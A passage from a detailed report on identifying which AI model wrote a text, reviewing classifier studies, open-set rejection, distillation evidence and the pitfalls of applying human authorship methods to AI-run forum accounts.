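The paraphrases and translations change most of the wording but keep the content, so the models must also differ in the content they produce. Summaries remove much of that content too, and accuracy drops accordingly. These tests show that information identifying the model survives rewriting. However, each classifier was trained on text rewritten in the same way as the test text, so one trained on ordinary output might not recognise a rewritten post.

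Changing how the software picks tokens leaves little trace in the text. When Sun and colleagues ran one Llama model at five temperatures from 0 to 1, a classifier identified the temperature only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Adjusting the temperature therefore does little to hide which model an operator is using.

### What survives rewording

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) removed several kinds of clue at once. They compared eight models, each from a different family, using 799 prompts and a simple classifier. Random guessing among the eight would be right 12.5% of the time.

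| Version of the text | All features | Layout, length and punctuation | Words and character runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 52.4% | 80.1% |
| Opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 67.0% | 25.6% | 67.8% |
| Paraphrased | 71.9% | 48.1% | 68.2% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 55.9% | 23.1% | 53.9% |

Layout, length and punctuation are useful clues, but anyone can remove most of them by pasting the text into a plain box. Wording is more informative and harder to remove. Even after the text was paraphrased and stripped, the classifier was right more than four times as often as guessing would be. Its overall scores are lower than Sun and colleagues' partly because it chose among more candidates and trained on about 640 texts per model, compared with their 10,000.

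Some of what remains may be structure, meaning which points a text makes and in what order. Madler (2026), in *SlopShape*, collected 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT and had five models each write a version of every post from a brief. Another model then answered 176 questions about each post's structure, such as whether it states its thesis before the first section. A classifier given only those answers separated human posts from AI ones with an average F1 of 0.970 on companies absent from its training data.

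Madler then had each model reword its own posts while keeping every claim. This removed an average of 73% of the 13-word sequences in a post, but the F1 score only fell to 0.961. The posts were still identifiable by their structure, which is familiar from corporate blogs. A typical AI post announces what it will cover, contrasts a modern approach with an outdated one, and ends by restating its thesis.

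All five models share that shape, so it helps more with detecting AI text than with identifying the model. When the classifier had to attribute each post to a human or to one of the five models, it was right for 68.6% of posts, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. It recognised almost all the human posts, so its accuracy on AI posts must have been roughly 63%. GPT-5.4 was the easiest to identify, with an F1 of 0.79, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest, at 0.54.

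The rewording result is about telling human posts from AI posts, and structure may be less useful for identifying the particular model once someone has reworded the text. The test of disguise was fairly gentle, since each model reworded its own work. Even a classifier that used only writing style saw its score fall just from 0.881 to 0.871, little more than the structural classifier's drop. The human posts ran from 600 to 2,500 words, while a 50-word complaint about water tests has much less structure to measure.

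### Why models write differently

Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of web text, which should make the models more alike. The later training differs more, because each company uses its own example answers and ratings. Sun and colleagues looked at its effect by comparing four open models with their base versions, which had been through only the first stage of training:

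| Test | Base versions | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral | 87.3% | 96.3% |
| The same, from formatting only | 38.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama or Qwen | 81.7% | 97.8% |

The models were easier to tell apart after later training, especially by their formatting. This isn't quite a fair comparison, because the base models continued passages from the web while the others answered chat prompts.

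Two further experiments isolate the effect of the training examples. In the first, Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. In the second, they trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

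Different models came to write alike after training on the same examples. Identical models also diverged in style when each was trained on different examples. This is strong evidence that later training can determine most of a model's recognisable style. Later training probably isn't the only cause, since the base versions were already fairly easy to tell apart. The second experiment also means that a developer who trains a model on another company's output may pass on that company's style.

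### Four model families in one role

Operators usually give a model a task, and the instructions might make different models sound the same. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, tested this on a system in which several models assess political statements. The system's prompts hid each model's identity from the others, in case the models favoured or protected one another. In an earlier paper, Dietrich had guessed that writing style would be only a weak clue to which model had written an assessment.

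Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 statements five times with the same instructions. One statement was that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without significant job losses. Dietrich trained a small language model, T5-base, to sort the texts into five classes, one for each of these four models and an "unknown" class made up of analyses by a Qwen model and a Llama model.

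A random split of these texts would have made the task too easy. One model's repeated analyses of the same statement had an average word similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for its analyses of different statements. A classifier could therefore succeed by finding a near-copy in its training data. To prevent this, Dietrich trained the classifier on analyses of 44 statements and tested it on analyses of the other 11, rotating until every statement had been in a test set. The average F1 was 0.991, and it was 0.978 on 24 new statements.

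Letting the same statements appear in both training and test data raised the score only slightly, to 0.996. But with about 220 training texts instead of 880, the overlap raised F1 from 0.866 to 0.941, so it matters most in small studies.

These results contradict the earlier guess, because the classifier could still tell the models apart when they shared a role and instructions. GPT-5.2 even had a catchphrase, "not verifiable as stated". But the test texts in the "unknown" class came from the same two models as its training texts, so the classifier was in effect choosing among five known sources.

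Dietrich also asked two language models to name the source from a list of the four commercial families, without training them for the task:

| Model asked | F1 without examples | F1 with 40 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.705 | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | About 0.20 | 0.387 |

Guessing would score about 0.25. The examples, ten from each family, came from statements that were not in the test. Claude evidently could compare styles very well but had not already learned what each family's analyses looked like. Dietrich suggests that Claude may have had an advantage in recognising its own writing. That can't be the main explanation for its score without examples, because it identified 97% of Gemini's texts and only 79% of its own.

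In *AI Has an Eye for AI* (June 2026), the pseudonymous blogger n8programs found a similar pattern when asking models whether a person or an AI had written a passage. GPT-4, from 2023, classified 52% of 100 passages correctly, about the same as guessing. After seeing four AI passages and four human ones, it classified 85% correctly. Models from early 2026 exceeded 90% with no examples, probably because their training data included far more AI-written text.

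### Maker, family and version

"Which model wrote this?" can be a question about the maker, such as Anthropic, the family, such as Claude Opus, or the exact version, such as Claude Opus 5.5. Desai and colleagues tested all three without giving any list of candidates. They had 34 models from 11 makers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, 75 texts per model, and asked five current models to name the source of each text:

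| Model asked | Right maker | Right family | Right version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The overall scores for identifying the maker are middling because accuracy was high for three makers and low for the other eight. Opus 5.5 named the right maker for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but only 20% of texts by models from the other eight. Fable 5.2's figures were 99.8% and 35%.

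The 98% figure is recall, not precision, so it does not show how often an "Anthropic" answer is correct. When the models failed to recognise text from one of the smaller makers, they often named Anthropic or OpenAI instead. If many accounts on a forum use models from smaller makers, a large share of the "Anthropic" answers could be wrong.

The exact version was easier to identify when the model had been public for longer. Opus 5.5 named the correct version for about half the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, and for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 was right for 64% of the texts by the three older models, but for one of 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. When the stronger models got the version wrong, they tended to name an older model from the same maker.

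This makes sense if the models learned the styles from text on the web, where text from a new version has had little time to appear. The maker's general style seems to carry over from one version to the next. Opus 5.5 could recognise the makers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which both came out later.

Desai and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers. The explanations from the three strongest models described the big makers' models in similar terms: GPT hedges its claims and omits the comma before "and" in a list, Claude uses dry wit and puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini piles up adjectives and invents named sources in news articles. These descriptions give human readers useful leads, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Some of the clues are also easily lost. For example, Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks would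 disappear on a forum whose software converts them all to one kind.

Having examples of each version helps, but closely related models are still hard to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish four sizes of Qwen2.5, and it picked the right one 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Modarres and colleagues distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B with 66.4% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. If their classifier is equally accurate for both versions, its answer for a single text has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is very weak evidence.

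The moderator can realistically expect to identify the model's maker reliably if it is one of the three biggest companies, but usually not the exact version. Neither would show that Harbourlight and mk1974 share an operator.

### Why test scores look better than real use

High scores such as 97% or 0.991 come from tests in which the new texts closely resemble the training texts. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on texts that differed more from the training texts. They considered four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, and trained the classifiers on news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews by the oldest version of each. The classifiers had to identify which of the five families a text's model belonged to, whatever its version, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The methods included Sun and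 colleagues' classifier and the researchers' own method, ATLAS, which adapts a language model separately to each family's writing and picks the family whose adapted model best predicts the text.

| Texts in the test | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same genres and versions as in training | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New genres, with a persona in the system prompt | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Newer versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
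| New genres, personas and newer versions | 65.3% | 74.3% |

The second row is encouraging for anyone trying to identify the model behind a persona. Changing both the persona and the genre, to patents and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, lowered performance by less than five percentage points. A change of version lowered it far more. A classifier trained on last year's models could be wrong about a third of the time on this year's, even though it only has to name the family. The models that Desai and colleagues tested did much better on new versions from the three biggest makers, probably because they had been exposed to writing by several generations of each maker's models, whereas these classifiers had been exposed to only one.

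Genre mattered less in Sun and colleagues' experiments, where classifiers trained on one collection of chat prompts were 88% to 99% accurate on three others. But all of those collections gave the models plenty of freedom in how to write. Modarres and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply on tightly constrained tasks, which leave less room for a model's habits to show.

Shared prompts also make the task easier than it would be on a forum. When every model in a test answers the same question under the same instructions, most of the variation between answers comes from the models themselves. Harbourlight and mk1974 may have had quite different instructions, which could make one model's posts look less alike or two models' posts look more alike.

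Modarres and colleagues measured how much other models' answers to the same prompt help identify which model wrote a text. They turned each response into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' responses to that prompt, leaving only what was distinctive about each one. This raised accuracy from 66.0% to 83.8%. To use this method, an investigator would need to know the prompt and give it to every candidate model, but forum posts don't include their prompts.

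Short responses can still be traced fairly accurately, at least with plenty of training data. Sun and colleagues' classifiers improved when given more of each response, up to about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. But when the team asked the four open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy only fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. It fell to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting. In both cases the team trained and tested the classifier on text written under the same restriction, so the results don't show how well one trained on long essays would handle short posts.

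The moderator has dozens of posts from each account, an advantage these tests don't allow for. She could classify every post and see which maker comes up most often. If a classifier were right for 65% of single posts and its mistakes were random, the right maker would almost certainly come up most. But classifiers often repeat the same mistake. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, the three strongest models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. If an account had sixty posts by that model, more than fifty could be attributed to the wrong maker.

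The moderator could get a more realistic result by making her own training data. She would ask each candidate model for short forum posts about the council and the water tests, under many different personas, and keep some personas out of the training set for testing. She wouldn't need many texts. Dietrich's classifier reached an F1 of 0.977 with about 440 training texts, although those were more uniform than forum posts would be. She would also need to add new examples whenever a maker released a new version of its model.

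## What if the true source model is not among the candidates?

If the moderator makes her own training set, it can only cover models she has thought of. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its trained parameters), alter it and run it privately, so Harbourlight's posts may come from a model she has never heard of.

### How a classifier becomes confidently wrong

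Suppose she trains a classifier on forum posts by Claude, GPT and Gemini. It scores how well a post fits each candidate's style, then turns the three scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that Sun and colleagues' classifier uses. She tries it on a post by Claude and on one by Kimi K3, which is not a candidate. The numbers are invented:

| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
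| Scores for the post by Claude | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores for the post by Kimi K3 | −6 | −9 | −10 |
| Probabilities for either post | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

The second post fits all three candidates badly, but the formula uses only the differences between scores, which are the same in both rows. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, an answer of "Claude, 93.6%" means only that Claude fits much better than GPT or Gemini.

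### Ways to answer "none of these"

The simplest remedy is to answer "unknown" whenever the classifier's highest probability falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the moderator would run the classifier on new posts by the three known models, note the highest probability for each post, and pick a value that 95% of the posts reach. This catches posts for which the probability is split between candidates, but not the Kimi K3 post in the table, which would pass a threshold of 90%.

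She could instead train a fourth class, "unknown", on posts by assorted other models. This has the weakness that Bevendorff and colleagues described for human writers, where adding person B to the training data fixes the problem only for B. In *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026) tried a broader version on images. They trained a classifier to separate DALL·E 3 images from real photographs and images by a few other generators. Then they added unlabelled images from the internet and trained the classifier to treat all of them as "not DALL·E 3", even though a few might have come from DALL·E 3. To stop it from rejecting everything, they capped its loss on the labelled images at about twice the original level. The extra training improved its results on generators missing from the labelled data, such as Midjourney and Firefly. The moderator could do something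 similar with a large, mixed collection of AI-written posts.

The moderator can also measure distance, using a neural network that turns each post into an embedding. She checks how far Harbourlight's post lies from the nearest examples by a known model. If 95% of new Claude posts lie within 0.3 of earlier ones and Harbourlight's lies 0.5 from the nearest example by any candidate, she rejects all the candidates. Distances don't have to sum to a fixed total, so a post can be far from every model at once. But the network has learned to separate the models in its training data, and may place unfamiliar ones less reliably. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (Álvarez Urueña, Huertas Tato and Camacho, 2025) labelled images by their 11 nearest neighbours, using 150 examples from each source. The best version had an average F1 of 97.3% on sources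 that the network had trained on and 52.3% on sources it had not.

The last remedy is to test one suspected model at a time instead of choosing from a list. The moderator could ask Claude for a few hundred more posts like those in her training set and use them as the known author's writing in a verification method. In the impostors method, posts by other models would serve as the impostors.

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, use the suspected model's own probabilities. Their test measures how surprising the text is to that model, on average, over its N tokens:

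log-perplexity = −[ln P(token 1) + ln P(token 2 | token 1) + … + ln P(token N | all earlier tokens)] ÷ N

The test compares the text's average surprise under the model with the average expected for the model's own writing. If the expected average is 2.0 and Harbourlight's text scores 2.9, the text probably came from another source. Radvand and colleagues prove that both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. For example, if 100 extra tokens halve the error rate, 200 cut it to a quarter.

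Some companies, including Anthropic, don't give customers these probabilities. An investigator can estimate them by repeatedly asking the model for the next token, and in most of the team's experiments 1,000 samples worked nearly as well as the exact values. The probabilities also depend on the prompt, which is a bigger problem for the moderator. A post Claude wrote may look improbable only because she can't see the instructions telling Claude to sound like a retired nurse. The proof also covers only sources that the test can distinguish from the suspected model, and text from a closely related model might be almost as probable under the suspected model as its own writing.

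*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related test to computer code. The test checks whether one model produced most of a set of samples, so a few can come from another model. A version for prose would suit an account with sixty posts.

### Scoring naming and rejection together

A system that rejects everything never names a wrong model, and one that rejects nothing never misses a right one. The open-set classification rate, or OSCR, takes account of both. Álvarez Urueña and colleagues define it from two quantities, each of which depends on the confidence threshold t:

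correct classification rate = texts by known models that get the right name with confidence above t ÷ all texts by known models

false positive rate = texts by unknown models that get any name with confidence of at least t ÷ all texts by unknown models

Here is an invented example with 100 texts of each kind:

| Threshold | Known texts with the right name | Unknown texts with any name |
|---|---|---|
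| 0 | 96 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 92 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 10 |

The score, often written AU-OSCR, is the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second at every threshold. A system that identifies known models perfectly but rejects at random scores 0.5. The score can't exceed the system's accuracy on texts from known models, so a system that attributes 96% of those texts correctly and rejects perfectly scores 0.96.

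### Results on text

There is little good evidence of this kind for text. The most informative recent test comes from Ko and colleagues, although they leave attribution with unseen model families to future work. They trained their method, ATLAS, on only three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini) and gave it texts by other models. ATLAS starts from a general language model and adapts one version of it to each family. They rejected a text if the general model predicted it better than all three adapted versions did.

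| Source of the texts | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Granite-3.0-8B, no reported link to the three families | 74.6% |
| Falcon3-7B, no reported link to the three families | 68.2% |
| Six models that learned from GPT, Claude or Gemini outputs | 0.6% to 30.2% |
| Seven recent models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot | At most 0.4% |

None of these models belonged to the three families, so a perfect system would have rejected every text. The rule rejected almost none of the texts by the seven recent models, which an operator is most likely to use today. It would have labelled 90.6% of the texts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro as GPT.

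The rule may be too lenient. Training on any chatbot's writing probably helps a general model predict other chatbots' writing. A stricter rule would reject more texts, including some that really are from GPT, Claude or Gemini. Falcon3 and Granite 3.0 are small models from late 2024, so they may have been easier to reject because they write less like current chatbots.

### What Dietrich held out

Dietrich's study of political analyses appears to offer a much better result, with its classifier reaching an F1 of 0.951 on the "unknown" class in the final test. The paper calls this an open-world class and describes the two models behind it, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, as unseen during training.

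The paper's account of the training data contradicts that description. Dietrich used Claude's classifications as the training labels for the four commercial families, but used the true labels for the "unknown" class. In each round of cross-validation, the classifier therefore trained on 220 of Qwen's and Llama's analyses, all labeled "unknown".

The final test held out 24 political statements but no models. The score of 0.951 is therefore a closed-set result. It shows that the classifier could recognise Qwen and Llama on new topics, but not how it would handle text from a sixth source. One could test that by training the "unknown" class on Qwen alone and testing it on Llama. Dietrich suggests adding DeepSeek in future work, and says the classifier might label its texts as GPT because, according to the paper, DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models.

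### A better test, on images

Image researchers have run the experiment that is missing for text. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, August 2026) randomly split 27 image generators into 17 known and 10 unseen ones, and repeated the split five times. A small neural network classifies 64-by-64-pixel patches of a picture and combines the results. It rejects the picture if the highest probability falls below a threshold.

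The network identified the right generator for 95.8% of pictures from known generators. Its AU-OSCR averaged 0.875 over the five divisions and was 0.918 on the best one. Perfect rejection would have given about 0.958, so most of the shortfall from a perfect score came from accepting pictures from unseen generators.

The average hides enormous differences. With the threshold set to accept 95% of pictures from known generators, these are some of the rejection rates:

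| Unseen generator | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 41% |
| Juggernaut, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL | 18% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |

The network tended to mistake fine-tuned versions for their relatives. It accepted most pictures by Juggernaut because other versions of Stable Diffusion XL were among the known generators. It also accepted Midjourney 6 pictures when Midjourney 7 was known. But DALL·E 3 had no such relative in the collection, and the network still attributed its pictures to other generators with high confidence, so family likeness can't explain all the errors.

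Livne and colleagues also grouped pictures from the unseen generators without labels. The software found five to nine groups when there should have been ten, mostly because it merged closely related generators, and nearly every group came mainly from one generator. If this worked for text, a moderator might learn that two accounts use the same unfamiliar model without being able to name the model.

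These results probably overstate what is possible with forum posts. The network relies on fine pixel texture that viewers don't notice. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels supplies 256 patches of this texture, while a 50-word post has nothing comparable.

### Models with parents

Rejection is hardest for related models because the categories overlap. Fine-tuning changes some of an existing model's writing patterns. Distillation trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs, which can pass on the teacher's style. Merging combines the parameters of several models, so the result has no single correct family.

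Ko and colleagues tested six public models with known teachers, two each for GPT, Claude and Gemini. ATLAS named the true teacher for between 63.3% and 93.6% of each model's texts, more often than it named either of the other two. GPT's two students started from different base models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and ATLAS still linked both to GPT. If one of these students had written Harbourlight's posts, the answer "GPT" would correctly identify where the style came from but name the wrong model as the writer.

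Classifiers can distinguish a student model from its teacher. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers that were 74.6% accurate for a Llama model and its student, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, where guessing would be right half the time. But these classifiers learned from labelled examples of both models. An investigator who doesn't know that the student exists has no such examples, and will tend to name the teacher.

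The same thing seems to happen when models identify writing from memory. The three strongest models in Desai and colleagues' test attributed nearly all texts by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, as they did with Kimi K3's. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT. These errors fit public reports of distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu and several other Chinese companies of distilling Claude, Elon Musk testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and the US government said in an advisory that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5.

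Another possible explanation is that models guess a famous name when they face unfamiliar writing. To separate the two explanations, Desai and colleagues looked at the reasons the models gave. When the models attributed an open-weight model's text to Claude, they mostly cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests they were guessing. The exceptions were texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All three identifying models noted Claude's dry wit in these texts, and some also noted its spaced dashes or its habit of returning to the opening at the end.

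### The dispute over Kimi K3

By then, whether Kimi K3 had learned from Claude was a diplomatic question. Moonshot released the model on July 15, 2026. A week later, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused the company of large-scale distillation aimed at Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it a "heist".

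China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). AI experts also objected, saying that the officials had not justified the claim and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable 5 had become public only on July 1 and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

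Xian's point about timing is a strong argument against the idea that Moonshot built Kimi K3 from scratch on Fable 5's public output. It is a weaker argument against the narrower accusation that Moonshot used that output in a late round of training on example answers, which takes much less time than building a model and strongly affects style. Earlier Claude models had also been available for years, so the timing counts against Fable 5 as the main source but not against Claude models in general.

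The stylistic evidence came later, in November. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6 to Moonshot, but nearly all of K3's to Claude. Moonshot's training may have changed suddenly. However, Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, before K3 came out, so it may have been familiar with only the older models. Desai and colleagues therefore compared the texts using a stylometric analysis that didn't depend on any model's prior knowledge. They found the same shift towards Claude, even after removing the dense style that recent models share.

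A match from ATLAS does not by itself show distillation, because ATLAS has to choose among GPT, Claude and Gemini and always picks one of them as closest. It matched 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude, though Fable 5.2 usually identified them as Moonshot's. When Ko and colleagues tried five more models, including Grok 4.7, ATLAS found all five closest to GPT.

K3's likeness to Claude is evidence of distillation only to the extent that it is more probable if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs than if it didn't. The six students with known teachers show that distillation often produces such a likeness, but nobody has measured how often it arises in other ways. Moonshot could have picked up Claude's writing from ordinary web pages, which now contain a lot of it, or from another model that had learned from Claude. Moonshot and Anthropic might also reward similar writing. Together, the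 likeness, the change since K2.6 and Anthropic's reports make it probable that Claude's text influenced K3. Style can't show whether Moonshot collected that text deliberately, whether it broke any rules to get it, or how much of K3's ability depends on it. Records of account activity and training data would be much better evidence on those points.

The moderator should read "Claude" as "Claude, or a model that writes like it". If Kimi K3 had written the posts and she asked Anthropic to look for the customer behind Harbourlight, Anthropic would find nothing.

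## Which assumptions about human style fail for model-generated text?

Suppose the moderator has good evidence that an AI model wrote the posts on both accounts. If she runs the impostors method or LambdaG on them, she might still get a high score. But a high score points to one person only under assumptions about how writers behave, which roughly hold for people but often fail for AI-run accounts.

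### Different people write differently

Everyone learns language from a different mix of conversations and reading, so any two people's habits differ somewhat. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, argue that each language model also has something like an idiolect. They took another team's 2024 collection of texts from six models, gave the same prompts to six newer models, and compared the rates of 150 common words in the texts about health misinformation. As a check, they ran one of the old models, Mistral 7B, twice more with different random seeds. On their main scale of style, which ran from about −11 to 11, the two new runs averaged 8.05 and 7.93. Each average drew on more than 400,000 words, so an estimate from a forum account would be much less precise.

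Rudnicka and Juzek also report that one person's writing varies more than one model's, and that two people differ more than two models do, although the people in their comparison had not answered the same prompts. A model's consistency would help the moderator if each operator had a private model, but all customers of a popular model share its idiolect.

Even different models share habits. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports that all 13 of its models overused "However" at the start of sentences, by 332% on average. Druck's *AI Tells* (2026), a study for the marketing firm Graphite, compared 90,000 articles by nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models with 10,000 human articles on the same topics. About 65% of the expressions the models overused were specific to one family, so about a third were shared by at least two. If the moderator uses 40 human members as impostors, mk1974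 could therefore win almost every round simply because AI wrote both its posts and Harbourlight's.

### How a shared model inflates the evidence

In an invented example of the same mistake, the moderator tests a method and finds that 80% of account pairs with the same operator reach a certain similarity, while only 1% of pairs of unrelated people do. If Harbourlight and mk1974 reach it, she calculates a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.01, or 80.

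The 1% came from people who wrote their own posts. Suppose that 30% of pairs of unrelated AI-run accounts use the same model, and that these pairs match 80% of the time, as often as pairs with one operator. The other 70% still match 1% of the time. The share of unrelated pairs that match is then:

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.247

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.80 ÷ 0.247, or about 3.2. If she had put the chance of a shared operator at 10% before comparing the posts, a ratio of 80 would raise it to 90%, but a ratio of 3.2 would raise it to only 26%.

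The 30% doesn't require everybody to use one model. Suppose half of the AI-run accounts use the most popular model, a fifth use another, a tenth use a third, and the rest are spread evenly over ten more. The chance that two random accounts share a model is then 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 10 × 0.02², or about 30%. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as sharing becomes more common:

| Unrelated pairs that share a model | Unrelated pairs that match | Likelihood ratio |
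|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 80 |
| 1% | 1.8% | 45 |
| 10% | 8.9% | 9 |
| 30% | 24.7% | 3.2 |
| 100% | 80% | 1 |

Once the moderator knows that both accounts use the same model, the bottom row applies. A match is then as likely with two operators as with one, so she cannot use it to infer who runs the accounts.

This example assumes that operators add nothing recognisable to the text. If their instructions made it distinctive enough that unrelated pairs with the same model matched only 40% of the time, the ratio in the 30% case would rise from 3.2 to 6.3. Some operators also use a different model for each account. If half of the same-operator pairs did that and matched only 1% of the time, the ratio would fall from 3.2 to 1.6.

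### One writer keeps one style

People write in only a moderately consistent style. *PromptPrint* (2026) studied chatbot prompts and found that users' styles differed clearly as a group, but a method based on style alone matched a single prompt to the right user only about 25% of the time. The same person wrote shorter, more commanding sentences when asking for code than when asking for facts. Still, most of a person's habits carry over between situations, and nobody can change all of them at once.

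An operator can change an account's writing style by choosing another model. In Rudnicka and Juzek's texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 25 times as many contractions as GPT-5.4 Mini. If one operator ran the account Harbourlight on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the account mk1974 on GPT-5.4 Mini, a verification method could correctly report that the wording came from two sources, even though the accounts share an operator.

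Personas change a model's style less. When Ko and colleagues added personas and changed the genre, their classifiers still recognised the model family at least 95% of the time. *LLMpedia* (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles under different political personas. Articles on the same subject shared few three-word sequences, with an overlap of 0.04 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their function words had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. *LLMpedia* takes this as confirmation that the model's identity stays stable beneath the persona.

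The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Very common words such as "the" dominate a cosine calculated from raw word rates, so almost any two English texts score highly. In the earlier three-word example, Harbourlight and the third forum member would score 0.996, although one used "but" more than twice as often as the other. A score of 0.97 between two personas shows a stable model only if two different models score clearly lower.

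The amount of variation also depends on the model and the instructions. Dietrich suspects that Gemini's style depends on context more than the styles of other model families do. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that some models reproduced the style of human texts very closely with the right prompt and settings.

### Style changes slowly

The writing style of a person or a community usually drifts over years. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Wording changed less from 2022 to 2023 than between any other two consecutive years, even though ChatGPT had just arrived. But small changes added up, and wording shifted more in the ten years to 2026 than in any other ten-year period in the conference's history. Readability changed less gradually, falling more between 2025 and 2026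 than it had from 1982 to 2020.

A model's style can change on the day its maker releases an update. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that began on November 12, 2025 and made its most-used model "warmer". The style of an account that relied on that model could have changed even if its operator changed nothing.

The measured differences between versions can be enormous:

| Habit | Older model | Newer model |
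|---|---|---|
| Contractions per million words | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 2,550 | Claude Haiku 4.5: 30,612 |
| Contractions per million words | GPT-3.5: 120 | GPT-4o: 1,085 |
| Em dashes, compared with human writers | GPT-4.1: 3.3 times as many | GPT-6 Astra: 88% fewer |

The contraction figures come from Rudnicka and Juzek. The em-dash figure for GPT-4.1 comes from Freeburg's *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), and the one for Astra comes from Druck. The em-dash comparison is rough because Freeburg and Druck used different human texts, and Freeburg's eight published essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words. But a change from well above the human rate to far below it is too large to dismiss.

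Other habits changed along with em dash use. Only 45% of the expressions that Druck found overused in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra were overused in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. A list of telltale phrases from one version could therefore mislead an investigator about the next.

In Rudnicka and Juzek's comparison, a model's generation predicted its style better than its family did. All six models in the 2024 group fell on one side of the main scale, and five of the six in the 2026 group fell on the other. The exception, Mistral Nemo, dates from mid-2024, so the split matches release dates even better than it matches the groups. This is consistent with the finding that Claude and GPT models keep recognisable habits from version to version, because the main scale accounted for only 37.6% of the variation in word rates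 and other habits can still reveal the maker.

Even an unchanged model may not write in exactly the same style when rerun. When Rudnicka and Juzek reran Mistral 7B, it used about 3,650 contractions per million words, compared with 2,956 in the 2024 texts. They suspect that differences in the software running the model contributed to the small shift they saw in its style.

A model update can make Harbourlight's posts from before and after it look like the work of different writers. It can also change every account using that model in the same week. If Harbourlight and mk1974 both stop using em dashes that week, the moderator may wrongly think that one person changed the settings on both, so she would need to check whether other AI-run accounts had changed too. A simultaneous change would be stronger evidence that one person runs both accounts if they used an open-weight model on a private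 computer, because the operator decides when to replace such a model.

### Habits are unconscious

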